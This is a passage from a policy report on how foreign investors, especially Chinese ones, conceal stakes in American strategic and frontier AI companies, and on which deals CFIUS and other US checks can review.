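A case from Italy comes closer to real concealment. Alpi Aviation, a small manufacturer in north-east Italy, supplied drones to the country's armed forces. In 2018 a Hong Kong company bought 75 percent of it. Three years later Italy's financial police said they had traced the buyer, through several other companies, to state-owned firms in mainland China. They also alleged that nobody had notified the government of the sale, although the rules on defence companies required it. Alpi denied breaking the law. In 2022 the government used its powers over strategic companies to annul the purchase.

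If the police were right, this was a failure of disclosure. Italy had the legal power to stop the sale and used it as soon as it knew enough, but by then the buyer had owned most of the company for over three years. Annulling the sale returns the shares, but it can't do much about drawings and know-how the buyer has already had time to study.

Canyon Bridge had more success in Britain than in Oregon. Within two weeks of Trump's order, Caixin Global's *Company Index* was listing the fund's $744 million bid for Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics chips. The purchase went through even though the Lattice case had made the fund's backers widely known, because Britain then had only narrow powers to stop foreign takeovers. It later passed a dedicated screening law.

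Events at Imagination also cast doubt on the argument Jones Day had made for Lattice, that a limited partner with no governance rights does not control a fund's companies. In 2020 China Reform tried to place its own representatives on Imagination's board, and retreated when British politicians objected. An investor who supplies all the money can apparently expect a say even without formal rights under the fund's documents. This makes CFIUS's judgement that Canyon Bridge was "still a Chinese entity" look more justified.

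### Two takeovers that CFIUS cleared

*How Some Chinese Companies Obscure Ties to China* (2025), written by Eli Clemens for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives two more examples, both completed purchases of American manufacturers.

The first target was an aircraft engine business with plants in Alabama and New York, which Teledyne Technologies sold to Technify Motor (USA) for $186 million in 2010. Despite its name, Technify belonged to AVIC, the state-owned group that builds China's military aircraft. AVIC had registered the company for this purchase. FLYING Magazine reported the Chinese connection within the year, and CFIUS reviewed and approved the deal.

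The engine maker, now called Continental Aerospace Technologies, has a red, white and blue eagle as its logo. Its website mentions AVIC but does not make clear that AVIC is Chinese. In 2013 AVIC produced the first piston engine of this type developed in China, and in 2016 a Chinese defence supplier said the takeover had helped China build engines for advanced combat drones. In 2020 the American government gave Continental a $7.43 million pandemic loan, which it later forgave.

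The second target, California Manufacturing & Engineering Company (CMEC), makes the lifting platforms that construction crews work from. Zhejiang Dingli, a Chinese manufacturer that also supplies the Chinese army, took it over in steps. It became a supplier to CMEC in 2016, bought 25 percent in 2018, raised its stake to 49.8 percent in 2023 and acquired the rest in 2024. According to Dingli's law firm, CFIUS approved the acquisition fairly quickly, but it is not known whether the committee attached conditions. Dingli then chose to trade under the name MEC, after an older American company that supplies the US military, and CMEC's company history page mentions neither Dingli nor China.

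ITIF calls such firms "false flag" companies and faults the government for failing to detect what they obscured, but its evidence only partly supports that criticism. The committee reviewed and approved both deals, so if it made a mistake, it misjudged how much an engine or a lifting platform matters. The companies played down information only after the reviews, when dealing with customers, job applicants and lending agencies, so they concealed it from the public and not from the regulator. This can still do some harm, because procurement officers and state development agencies have no CFIUS file to consult.

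### Recurring patterns

Some features appear in several of these cases, though each also has innocent uses.

The most familiar kind of front company is a buyer that looks local but has one foreign backer, such as Canyon Bridge or Technify Motor (USA). An American name and address can mislead an official, but look-through still applies. Lattice's lawyers raised the harder question of whether a passive investor controls a fund that would have no money without it. A fund with one investor is a different case from a fund with thirty unrelated investors, even if their partnership agreements are identical.

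The Lattice and Alpi deals both involved companies in intermediate jurisdictions, which for Lattice were the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. Buyers can also use purely domestic companies, as the purchase of the trailer park beside the Missouri bomber base shows. Swift and Soh report that the park's buyers used a web of American shell companies, apparently without any CFIUS review. They name the owners as a Canadian couple with ties to Miles Guo, who claims a past affiliation with Chinese intelligence, but these ties do not prove that Beijing bought the park.

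Dingli's purchase of CMEC is the clearest example of buying in stages. By the time it sought full control, Dingli had been a supplier for eight years and a shareholder for six, so the last step changed less than a takeover by a stranger would have. A small first stake can also let an investor get to know a target. Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed chip group, disclosed a stake of roughly 6 percent in Lattice in the same month that China Reform made its approach, though nothing suggests the two were working together. Staged purchases are harder to get past CFIUS if officials look at the investor's rights instead of its percentage stake, as the American definition of control requires.

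In an indirect purchase, the buyer acquires a parent company and the sensitive business comes with it. Examples include Wright USA and Farasis Energy, a battery company that an American and a Canadian founded in Silicon Valley in 2002. Farasis had US government grants and worked on a project with military research funding before it moved to China in 2009, leaving a research subsidiary in California. According to ITIF, it received $13.49 million from the US government and an American car-industry consortium between 2002 and 2023, most of it after the move. In 2025 an investment company owned by the city of Guangzhou became the controlling shareholder of the Chinese parent, and so gained control of the Californian subsidiary without buying anything in the United States.

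The Guangzhou company and its affiliates took control of Farasis with only a 16.1 percent stake and installed one of their own managers as chairman. ITIF lists nine Chinese state-linked beneficial owners of Farasis, which together hold 22 percent. Their stakes range from 7.9 percent, held by Guangdong province's finance department, to 0.1 percent, held by a national agency. A register that recorded only shareholdings above 25 percent would miss all nine, even if it counted them as a single owner.

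Buyers may also rebrand a company after purchasing it. In 2017, China's commerce ministry recommended that Chinese companies abroad localise, which it said meant playing down their home-country identity. ITIF, a think tank, reads this advice as part of a state strategy of obfuscation, but accepts that branding alone is not a security problem. Multinationals from many countries do something similar to increase sales, so a patriotic logo is very weak evidence of a hidden owner.

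All of these patterns come from fairly old deals. ITIF expects current buyers to prefer quieter methods that involve no takeover to announce, such as lending to a company or investing through several layers of venture funds. That is plausible, and AI startups do raise money in these ways, but the think tank offers few recent cases to support it. Its main example is TuSimple, a self-driving truck company with headquarters in both California and China. TuSimple had signed a national security agreement with the US government and, by ITIF's account, sent money and trade secrets to China anyway. The government knew about the company's Chinese connection but had trouble enforcing the agreement.

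### What nobody can count

Nobody can calculate from the known cases how often such purchases succeed, because fully concealed ones are never discovered. The known cases also don't establish that hidden buyers are usually clumsy or usually Chinese. Chinese buyers may simply be easier to trace. In 2016, the Chinese corporate register was open enough for Reuters to follow Canyon Bridge's money to the State Council, and American think tanks pay for databases that specialise in Chinese companies. Fewer people look for hidden owners from the Gulf or Russia, or for private billionaires without state backing, and some of these would leave less of a trail.

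Successful screening is also undercounted. CFIUS keeps its decisions confidential, and the law firm Akin Gump explains that parties who expect a refusal typically withdraw before the committee makes a formal recommendation to the president, to avoid bad publicity. Outsiders may never learn that the committee stopped a deal, let alone whether the buyer had tried to disguise itself. The Lattice case is well documented because the buyer kept pursuing the deal until the president decided, and because a trial over share tips later put the negotiations on the public record.

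## Have hidden investors already bought into frontier AI companies?

Hidden investors have already bought into frontier AI companies on a small scale. The best-documented case is SpaceX, which became a frontier AI company when it took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab. The merger took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined valuation at $250 billion, or a fifth. From that day, every SpaceX shareholder, including any hidden ones, owned a small part of a leading lab without choosing to.

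SpaceX kept its shareholder list secret while it was private. As with Lattice, much of what outsiders know about its hidden shareholders comes from a court case, here a Delaware lawsuit between two investors.

### The Leo Group purchase

As a private company, SpaceX had a say in every sale of its shares, even those between outsiders. A few funds, mostly run by people with personal ties to Musk, held shares directly. Other investors held stakes indirectly by putting money into those funds, usually for a large fee. One of the fund managers was Iqbaljit Kahlon, whose firm, Tomales Bay Capital, bought SpaceX stock and sold interests in the funds that held it.

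In 2021 Kahlon had the chance to buy more than $500 million of SpaceX stock from a Florida private equity firm. That June he told an associate he would accept "no one from mainland China", but by November he was raising money there. He offered Leo Group, a Shanghai-based company, quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its chief financial officer. Leo sent $50 million. One of Leo's executives later testified that, on their first call, Kahlon's side had advised against disclosing SpaceX's name.

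Leo then mentioned SpaceX in a regulatory filing, and the Chinese business press reported it. The filing, rather than any American regulator, brought the planned stake to light. SpaceX had the purchase cancelled and bought much of the half-billion-dollar block itself. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that the coverage was "not helpful for our company as a government contractor". SpaceX stayed on good terms with Kahlon and let his firm keep buying large amounts of its stock.

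In March 2025, ProPublica published testimony from the lawsuit that followed. Kahlon testified that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors but found them "acceptable" if they invested through offshore vehicles, such as companies in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands. His lawyers added in a filing that he had helped Chinese investors buy this way several times and knew of many others who owned shares.

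Foreigners often buy American stock through Cayman companies to save tax, but it is odd for the American company to prefer the arrangement. ProPublica asked 13 lawyers and other experts about it. Twelve had never heard of an American company requiring this and could think of no purpose for it except to conceal Chinese ownership. The thirteenth had heard of companies doing it for that reason. The experts also offered a more innocent explanation, that SpaceX wanted to keep legal investments from attracting the attention of the press and Congress.

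The evidence that these stakes existed is stronger than the evidence that SpaceX had a policy of hiding them. The account of the policy comes from Kahlon, whose conduct was at issue in the lawsuit. Johnsen testified that there was no formal policy, but that he told the people running the funds to avoid owners from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Nobody asked him, in the public part of his deposition, whether investing through an offshore company made a difference. He also said he had discussed Chinese ownership with Kahlon and trusted him to bring in only investors SpaceX approved of, which somewhat supports Kahlon's account.

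In another part of his testimony, given in 2024 and made public in October 2025, Kahlon said that SpaceX "obviously" had Chinese investors and that some were "directly on the cap table". ProPublica noted that all previously known Chinese investors had gone through a middleman's fund. A direct shareholder is harder for a company to overlook. But Kahlon gave no names or amounts, and he may have been counting offshore companies with Chinese owners as direct investors.

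### The investor list

Delaware's courts unsealed a list of Tomales Bay's investors in June 2026, after ProPublica requested the records and Tomales Bay lost an appeal to the state's supreme court. The list contains hundreds of names, many of them unremarkable, such as Betsy DeVos, a former US education secretary. ProPublica found at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. Each invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021, and all appeared to be wealthy businesspeople or their children. Some of the funds may also have held shares in other companies, so some of the money may not have gone into SpaceX.

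The entries below include some with addresses elsewhere.

| Investor | Amount | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A company owned by David Su | $15 million, 2020 | Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture capital firm MPCi |
| HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company | About $10 million, 2020 | Not known |
| Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, which has an office in Qatar | About $48 million, 2017 to 2020 | Not known; Bracket has money from the Qatari royal family |
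| AM FIG Cayman Limited, with an address in Doha | About $10 million, 2020 | Not known |

Su's investment raises the clearest conflict of interest. MPCi has backed several of SpaceX's Chinese competitors, including two satellite companies that the US government later sanctioned for allegedly helping the Russian mercenary group Wagner. There is no evidence that Su did anything improper. MPCi said that he received no non-public information about SpaceX and that he is a Singapore citizen living in Singapore. According to a 2024 profile, however, he had spent nearly all his time in China over the previous two decades.

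HAL9001 resembles Morrow's chain more closely because it is an American company whose backers nobody has named. The venture capitalist who signed its registration papers had co-owned a firm that the US Treasury fined for managing a different investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch. Nobody has accused the venture capitalist personally of wrongdoing, and a Tomales Bay spokesperson said the oligarch was not involved in the SpaceX investment.

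A lawyer for Tomales Bay said that the vast majority of the investors on the list, if not all, are not citizens of Russia, China or any other foreign adversary, and that some have a mailing address in one of those countries but live elsewhere. The objection is fair, because an address is poor evidence of nationality. But an American address doesn't rule out foreign owners either. HAL9001 has one, so a search for Chinese and Russian addresses would miss it whoever its owners are.

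The lawyer also said that the investors were passive limited partners who received only the fund's accounts and quarterly valuations. Kahlon had offered Leo much more, but SpaceX cancelled the purchase, and there is no public evidence that any Chinese investor got the promised visits or interviews. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor at Indiana University who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the government's main concern would be whether investors had learned anything non-public about SpaceX's technology or strategy, and that the size of their stakes would matter less.

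Those stakes were tiny. SpaceX was worth $33.3 billion in 2019, so even $40 million would have bought only about 0.12 percent of it. An investor in 2018 could also hardly have been aiming at xAI, which Musk didn't found until 2023. Profit is enough to explain the investments. SpaceX's value grew about eightyfold between 2019 and June 2026, though new shares and middlemen's fees would have reduced an early investor's gain.

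The public record supports the claim that these investors were hidden from the public, but it is still unclear whether regulators knew about them or whether anyone hid them from the government. A company has to report Chinese investment unprompted only in limited circumstances, and nobody has shown that SpaceX or Kahlon withheld a name from an official entitled to it.

### Hidden stakes in xAI itself

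Some Chinese investors bought into xAI itself before the merger. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that three Chinese-backed asset managers had sold investors more than $30 million of shares in SpaceX, xAI and Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, over the previous two years (summarised in Reuters, *Chinese investors privately take stakes in Elon Musk's companies*, 2025). The managers used special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), which hid the investors' names from the public and avoided trouble with American authorities and with companies wary of Chinese money.

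This appears to be the only public evidence of hidden purchases of shares in a frontier AI lab itself, and it is limited. The $30 million covers three companies, with no separate figure for xAI. Even if all of it had gone into xAI at the lab's 2024 valuation of $24 billion, it would have bought about an eighth of 1 percent of the company. People involved in the deals said the investors wanted profit and had little interest in acquiring technology. The people who said this earn their living from such deals and were unlikely to say otherwise, but an SPV investor several steps removed from the company would have had little chance of obtaining technology anyway.

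### The Pentagon's check on its contractors

SpaceX builds spy satellites, so it also faces a check that doesn't depend on a purchase. Before a company can work with classified information, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines it for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to make decisions that could expose classified information or harm classified work.

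The company supplies the information on a questionnaire, Standard Form 328. It reports whether any foreign person owns, directly or indirectly, 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, and whether 10 percent or more of any class of its voting shares is held by nominees or through other arrangements that don't identify the beneficial owner. If the agency finds foreign influence, it can require protective measures. For a small investor, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with control may have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances.

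Stakes like those on the Tomales Bay list are far below these levels. In 2019, 5 percent of SpaceX would have cost about $1.7 billion, roughly forty times the largest stake on the list. The question about unidentified owners could cover many small holdings together, but only if the company knows and reports that the investors behind a fund are unknown. CFIUS generally has no authority over small, purely passive stakes, although experts told ProPublica that federal officials regularly ask companies to add up all their Chinese investment.

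Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, asked the Pentagon to use its powers anyway. In a letter of 5 February 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they called for an immediate FOCI review of SpaceX and argued that its merger with xAI three days earlier made the review more urgent. Their eleven questions included how many shares investors with ties to China owned, whether those investors had access to non-public information, whether the Pentagon had known about them before the press did, and whether it had consulted the Treasury about a possible CFIUS case.

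The senators acknowledged that there was no public figure for Chinese ownership of SpaceX and no sign that these investors had influenced how it is run. They wrote that "company insiders" had told Leo not to disclose SpaceX's name, but the testimony they relied on concerned a call with Kahlon, a middleman. They asked for answers by 20 February, and there seems to be no public reply. House Democrats had sent the Pentagon a similar letter in 2025, and ProPublica could not establish whether any action followed.

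This check doesn't cover every AI lab. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, but a lab with no classified work has no reason to fill in the form. The Pentagon has proposed extending foreign-ownership disclosure to 38,000 contractors, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. Lawyers and trade groups complain that the proposal could delay purchases and that its exception for commercial contractors is unclear. That exception could matter a lot for AI, since a lab may sell the government much the same model it sells to everyone else.

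### The labs' own rules

No government check reliably covers small stakes, so the main barrier has been the labs' own control over who can hold their shares. OpenAI (2025) warned in July 2025 that nobody can transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any transfer without it is void. The warning covers interests in SPVs that own OpenAI shares, digital tokens representing those interests, and forward contracts, in which a shareholder promises to hand over shares or their value later.

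Anthropic (2026) set out a stricter rule that February, when it too was private. Any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in that stock, was void without its board's approval, and SPVs could not acquire the stock at all. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) reported that on 12 May the company named eight firms that were offering its shares without permission. These firms worked in the secondary market, where employees and early investors in private companies sell their shares. By August, Anthropic's notice listed only one firm, and the company cautioned that removing a firm's name did not mean it approved of the firm.

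Rules against unapproved share sales work because a company keeps the register of its own shareholders. If the company refuses to register a buyer, the buyer gets no votes and no information, and may be left with only a claim against the seller. OpenAI also warns that a forbidden deal may invalidate the underlying shares, which gives existing shareholders a reason to refuse one.

The rules are much weaker when the registered shareholder stays the same. A lab may not know who the limited partners are in a venture fund it has approved, or notice when they change. A private promise to pass on the profit from some shares does not appear on the cap table. A lab would have to learn of such arrangements from a tip, a dispute or an advertisement. The firms on Anthropic's list were openly looking for customers, so they were among the easiest to find.

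These notices were written to protect the public from fraud and the company from shareholders it hasn't chosen, not to screen for security risks, and neither one mentions nationality. OpenAI seems to have a separate policy on nationality. The New York Times' *As Some A.I. Firms Go Public, China Is Being Shut Out* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of the discussions who said that OpenAI had barred Chinese investors from its private funding rounds.

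Companies decide how strictly to enforce their transfer restrictions. SpaceX had the power to stop the Leo purchase and did so soon after the news came out. But it had also left much of the choice of investors to a trusted middleman, who earned fees on the money he brought in. A lab that needs cash quickly might be just as relaxed about who is behind a fund.

### Shares on the stock market

SpaceX moved from preferences to a ban for its public offering in June 2026. Chan's *Chinese, HK investors banned from SpaceX IPO on security grounds* cites sources who said the lead banks told the other banks selling the shares not to accept orders from customers in mainland China or Hong Kong, including private banking clients. The reason given to the banks was internal guidance on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology and technical data.

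Those rules restrict what SpaceX can share with foreigners, including its own foreign employees. But a person who buys a few shares on the stock market receives no technical data, so the ban looks more like caution than a legal requirement. Aaron Bartnick, a former White House official who worked on CFIUS policy, told The New York Times that the ban appeared to be voluntary. Bankers in the region thought it was probably the first time a major American offering had excluded investors from mainland China and Hong Kong. A month earlier, the AI chipmaker Cerebras had let those investors take part in its offering.

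Such a ban can stop a Hong Kong resident who places an order under their own name. It is less effective against a Cayman fund with a London manager, unless the bank asks who the fund's investors are and gets a truthful answer. Chan notes that a decade ago Chinese investors often backed American startups through such offshore vehicles, which obscured where the money came from.

The ban also covered only the first sale. Once trading begins, shareholders can sell to anyone with a brokerage account and do not need the company's approval. The company may not know who the new owners are, because its register mostly lists intermediaries that hold shares for clients. American law requires anyone who holds more than 5 percent to disclose it, but at SpaceX's mid-June value of $2.7 trillion, an investor could have held up to $135 billion in shares without exceeding that threshold. Anthropic's rule against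 unapproved transfers cannot apply to the shares that have traded on Nasdaq since November. OpenAI is still private, so it can refuse a buyer.

A listing also reduces what a small shareholder can get, which probably makes the loss of this screen less serious. A listed company is not allowed to give favoured investors important information before everyone else, so the private briefings that Kahlon offered Leo would be hard to arrange lawfully. A small shareholder's votes also bring little influence. At SpaceX, shareholders need 3 percent of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to put most kinds of proposal to a meeting.

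Investors who want only the profit may not need shares. *China Shut Out of the Biggest IPO in History*, from the newsletter Prof G Media, reports that Chinese investors have used crypto tokens to imitate the returns on SpaceX stock. These tokens give their owners no stake in the company.

### State investors under their own names

The foreign governments with the largest known stakes in frontier labs invested openly. In most cases the lab itself announced the investors' names. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Oman's in xAI. xAI's merger with SpaceX turned their xAI shares into SpaceX shares.

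These investors could still do harm, but because they are known, others can argue about them and the lab can set terms, which it can't do for a shareholder it doesn't know about. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf. Amodei conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, and said that Anthropic wanted purely financial investment because he worried about the influence such investors could gain.

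The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic shows how a large block of shares can change hands in the open. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had paid $500 million for nearly 8 percent of Anthropic before it collapsed in November 2022. In March 2024, the managers of its bankruptcy agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million to help repay creditors. They listed the buyers in a court filing. The largest, at about $500 million, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, whose name doesn't reveal that it belongs to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Reporters identified the owner within hours. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, so the company had some say in who bought the shares.

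Mubadala's stake was more than ten times the size of the largest one that ProPublica traced to an investor with an address in China, Hong Kong or Russia, but Mubadala was publicly known as the owner from the start. It bought the stake in a bankruptcy sale, which needs a judge's approval and involves papers that creditors can read. Tomales Bay's list of investors became public only after a lawsuit and a ruling by Delaware's supreme court.

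FTX was publicly known to be the buyer in the original purchase, but the source of its money was hidden. Evidence at the 2023 fraud trial of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, indicated that customers' deposits had paid for the stake. There is no sign that Anthropic knew. Its cap table correctly listed FTX, but cap tables don't record where shareholders' money comes from.

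## Which purchases of an American AI company can the US government review?

CFIUS can review almost any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American AI company, no matter how many companies the foreigner buys through. It has less power over smaller stakes, and most of the hidden investments in SpaceX and xAI were probably too small and too passive for it to review. Even when it can review a deal, it often relies on the buyer to report it, because the law requires filing in only a few situations.

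The committee has existed since 1975, and Congress has since expanded its powers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025). A 1988 amendment to the Defense Production Act gave its reviews of foreign takeovers a basis in law. A 2018 law extended the reviews to some investments that do not give the foreign investor control, and made some filings mandatory. The detailed rules are in Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

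### Who counts as foreign

The US Treasury's 2020 regulations define a foreign person as a foreign individual, government or company, or any entity that one of them controls or could control. Indirect control counts, so Morrow's control makes Holdco, Dealco and Bidco all foreign persons. If Bidco were registered in Delaware, it would be both a US business and a foreign person, as in one of the official examples.

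The regulations count both legal and beneficial ownership, including ownership through an agent, so Morrow's ownership of Holdco counts even though a lawyer holds the shares. In one of the regulations' examples, a foreign company gives money to an American citizen, who informally agrees to buy all the shares of a US business on its behalf. If the aim is to get around the law, CFIUS can review the purchase even though the only buyer on paper is an American.

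An offshore address doesn't automatically make a company foreign. A Cayman company isn't a foreign entity if it can show that Americans ultimately own most of its equity. But it is still a foreign person if a foreign shareholder controls it.

### Takeovers and smaller stakes

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. As the earlier examples of 7 and 9 percent stakes showed, control depends more on an investor's rights than on the size of its stake. A buyer also can't avoid review by promising not to use its control. In one of the U.S. Department of the Treasury's examples, the buyer plans to keep all the existing American directors, and in another it agrees not to use its votes for ten years. Both deals count as foreign takeovers because the buyer acquires the power to control the business, whether or not it uses that power. So a pledge by Bidco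 to leave the lab's researchers alone would not keep the deal out of review.

For stakes that fall short of control, the business has to be a "TID US business", one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also get at least one of three things:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for one
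- a part in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

The rule has no minimum stake size. A 4 percent stake qualifies if it comes with a board observer's seat or a right to be consulted about licensing a critical technology. A passive investor who buys 7 percent on the open market and gets no special rights is outside the rule. Financial results don't count as technical information, and neither does a notice that a prototype is finished if it gives no technical details.

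An AI lab may count as a TID business because it holds sensitive data about its customers. Sensitive data includes information about people's health or financial distress that the company can link to individuals. The company must generally have collected it on more than a million people within a year, or plan to do so as part of its main product. This minimum doesn't apply to a company that tailors its products to American military or intelligence agencies. The company behind a popular chatbot probably qualifies, since many users discuss their health with it. A small lab with few customers may not. CFIUS could then review a takeover of the lab but not a minority stake, unless the lab also had critical technology or infrastructure.

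### Deals outside the committee's powers

CFIUS generally can't review a greenfield investment, in which a foreigner founds a new American company, because the foreigner isn't buying a US business. The official example is a foreign company that sets up an American subsidiary, builds a factory, hires workers and buys the technology it needs.

The exception is narrower than it sounds. A startup counts as a business if its founders had incorporated it, hired people, registered a web domain and rented an office before the foreign investor arrived. Latham & Watkins also warns that CFIUS may treat a set of contracts and intellectual property assembled for a company that doesn't exist yet as a business.

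This gap matters more for AI than for industries that take decades to build, because a new lab can hire experienced researchers and rent its computing power. xAI, founded in 2023, was worth $24 billion the following year. If a foreign investor had founded a company like that from nothing, CFIUS would have had no takeover to review, although it could review the company's later purchases of other American businesses.

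A sale of technology alone can also be outside the rules. In another official example, a foreign company buys proprietary software without any staff, customer lists or other business assets. CFIUS can't review the purchase as a takeover because the software isn't a business. The example predates today's AI models, but a sale of only model weights looks very similar. CFIUS could review the sale if the buyer also took over the brand, the customers and the web domains. It generally can't review ordinary loans either, unless the lender gets rights like an owner's or is about to take over a business through a default.

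The regulations cover purchases that arise from bankruptcy. In one of their examples, a company that stopped work a year earlier still counts as a business because its equipment, technology and customer lists are usable. CFIUS could therefore review a foreigner's purchase of an insolvent AI lab, whether the lab was still operating or idle.

### Foreign money in American funds

Many AI companies raise money from venture funds, whose limited partners may be foreign. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* sets out when a foreign limited partner can sit on a fund's advisory committee without making a reviewable investment in the companies the fund invests in. The fund must have a general partner who isn't foreign and who alone manages it. Neither the advisory committee nor the foreign partner may control the fund's investments, and the foreign partner must not have the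 power to choose or dismiss the general partner, or set its pay, on its own. The foreign partner must also have no access to the technical information of the company receiving the investment and no rights on that company's board.

These conditions depend on who holds power within the fund, not on its address. Skadden (2018), another law firm, noted that even before the 2018 law, CFIUS disregarded the American headquarters of "captive" funds that foreign owners controlled. CFIUS's treatment of Canyon Bridge, whose money came from a single Chinese state investor, is consistent with that practice.

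A limited partner can also lose the exemption even if the fund keeps it. In an example in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, a fund with an American manager buys 10 percent of a company that makes critical technology and doesn't have to report the purchase. But if one of the fund's foreign limited partners receives the company's technical information, that partner's indirect investment must be reported.

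The Treasury confirmed in guidance in May 2023 that the committee can ask for limited partners' names. The committee can do this even when their investments are exempt. But it first needs a reason to look at the deal, and an American fund's purchase of a few percent of a lab may not provide one.

### When a buyer has to file

Most buyers can choose whether to report a deal. But the law requires a filing for purchases of TID businesses when a foreign government backs the buyer or when the target's technology needs an export licence. The parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes or risk a fine.

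#### State-owned buyers

A filing is required if the buyer acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the buyer. If the state holds its interest through other companies, eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* explains how to calculate it. Its main rule is that a parent's interest in a company below it counts as 100 percent. A parent is anyone who holds at least 50 percent of a company's votes, has rights to at least 50 percent of its profits, or runs it as general partner.

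Suppose a foreign state's investment fund owns 60 percent of company A, A owns 50 percent of company B, and B buys 26 percent of an AI lab. All the shares carry equal votes and rights to profits. B is a foreign person, the lab holds enough personal data to be a TID business, and the stake comes with a board seat.

For example, a foreign state owns 60 percent of company A, A owns 50 percent of company B, and B buys 26 percent of an American AI lab. Because A owns 50 percent of B, it is B's parent, and its interest in B counts as 100 percent. The state's interest in B is therefore 60 percent. The parties must file because this is above the 49 percent threshold and B's interest in the lab is above the 25 percent threshold. If the holdings were simply multiplied, the state would have only 30 percent of B, and the parties would not have to file.

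Now suppose A owns 45 percent of B. A is no longer B's parent, and the percentages are multiplied as they stand.

| | A owns 50 percent of B | A owns 45 percent of B |
|---|---|---|
| Is A the parent of B? | Yes | No |
| A's interest in B counts as | 100 percent | 45 percent |
| The state's interest in B | 60% × 100% = 60 percent | 60% × 45% = 27 percent |
| Does it reach 49 percent? | Yes | No |
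| B's stake in the lab | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| Must the parties file? | Yes | Not on this ground |

In the official examples, the state's own holding at the top of the chain keeps its real percentage, so the state fund's stake in A counts as 60 percent, not 100 percent, even though the fund is A's parent. In one example, a government owns 75 percent of a company that holds 49 percent of the buyer. Under the regulation, the government's interest in the buyer is 36.75 percent, which is 75 percent of 49 percent.

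With A's stake in B at only 45 percent, the parties don't have to file, but CFIUS can still review the deal. If the rest of B is spread among many small shareholders, A may well control B, and the state would then control both companies. If the parties don't file, CFIUS would have to learn about the deal from someone else before it could open a case.

When a general partner runs a fund, the mandatory filing rule counts only the foreign state's interest in the general partner. A state that supplies nearly all of a fund's money as a limited partner doesn't meet this test. CFIUS's power to review is much broader than the duty to file, so it may still decide, as it did with Canyon Bridge, that the investor has too much influence.

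#### Technology that needs an export licence

A filing is also compulsory if the target makes or develops a critical technology that it would need American authorisation to export to the buyer, or to anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the buyer. This rule applies regardless of state ownership. There are several exceptions, including one for technology that qualifies for certain export licence exemptions. In an example from the eCFR, a company based in one country buys an American manufacturer. The manufacturer could export its technology to that country without a licence, but the parties must still file because a citizen of another country, for which it would need a licence, owns 25 percent of the buyer.

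Investors with close enough ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom are exempt from mandatory filing, but CFIUS can still review their takeovers.

### Are model weights a critical technology?

The second ground would cover most foreign purchases of a frontier AI lab if its model weights were a critical technology, but at present they don't seem to be.

Most of the legal category comes from other lists. It includes weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens, and goods and technology on the Commerce Department's export control list that the department controls for certain reasons, such as national security or regional stability. It also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a 2018 export law. An extremely advanced technology may not be on any of these lists.

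In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, added the weights of some advanced AI models to its control list. The control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers haven't published the weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger set of rules on AI chips. BIS said national security required the controls, so the listed weights would very probably have counted as critical technology.

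The rule took effect that month, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, the audit arm of Congress. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it. But BIS did not remove the text from the regulations, and Miller & Chevalier (2026) found it still there more than a year later. During that period, a cautious lawyer could have argued that weights were still a listed technology for CFIUS purposes, even though nobody was enforcing the control.

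That uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally rescinded the old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) summarises the changes, which concern chips, the factories that make them, and data centres that rent out computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The changes require data centres and chip exporters to check whether people in those countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. The summary mentions no new control on model weights, so a Chinese-owned front company may face more questions when it rents chips than when it buys part of an AI lab.

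#### What this means for a lab's buyer

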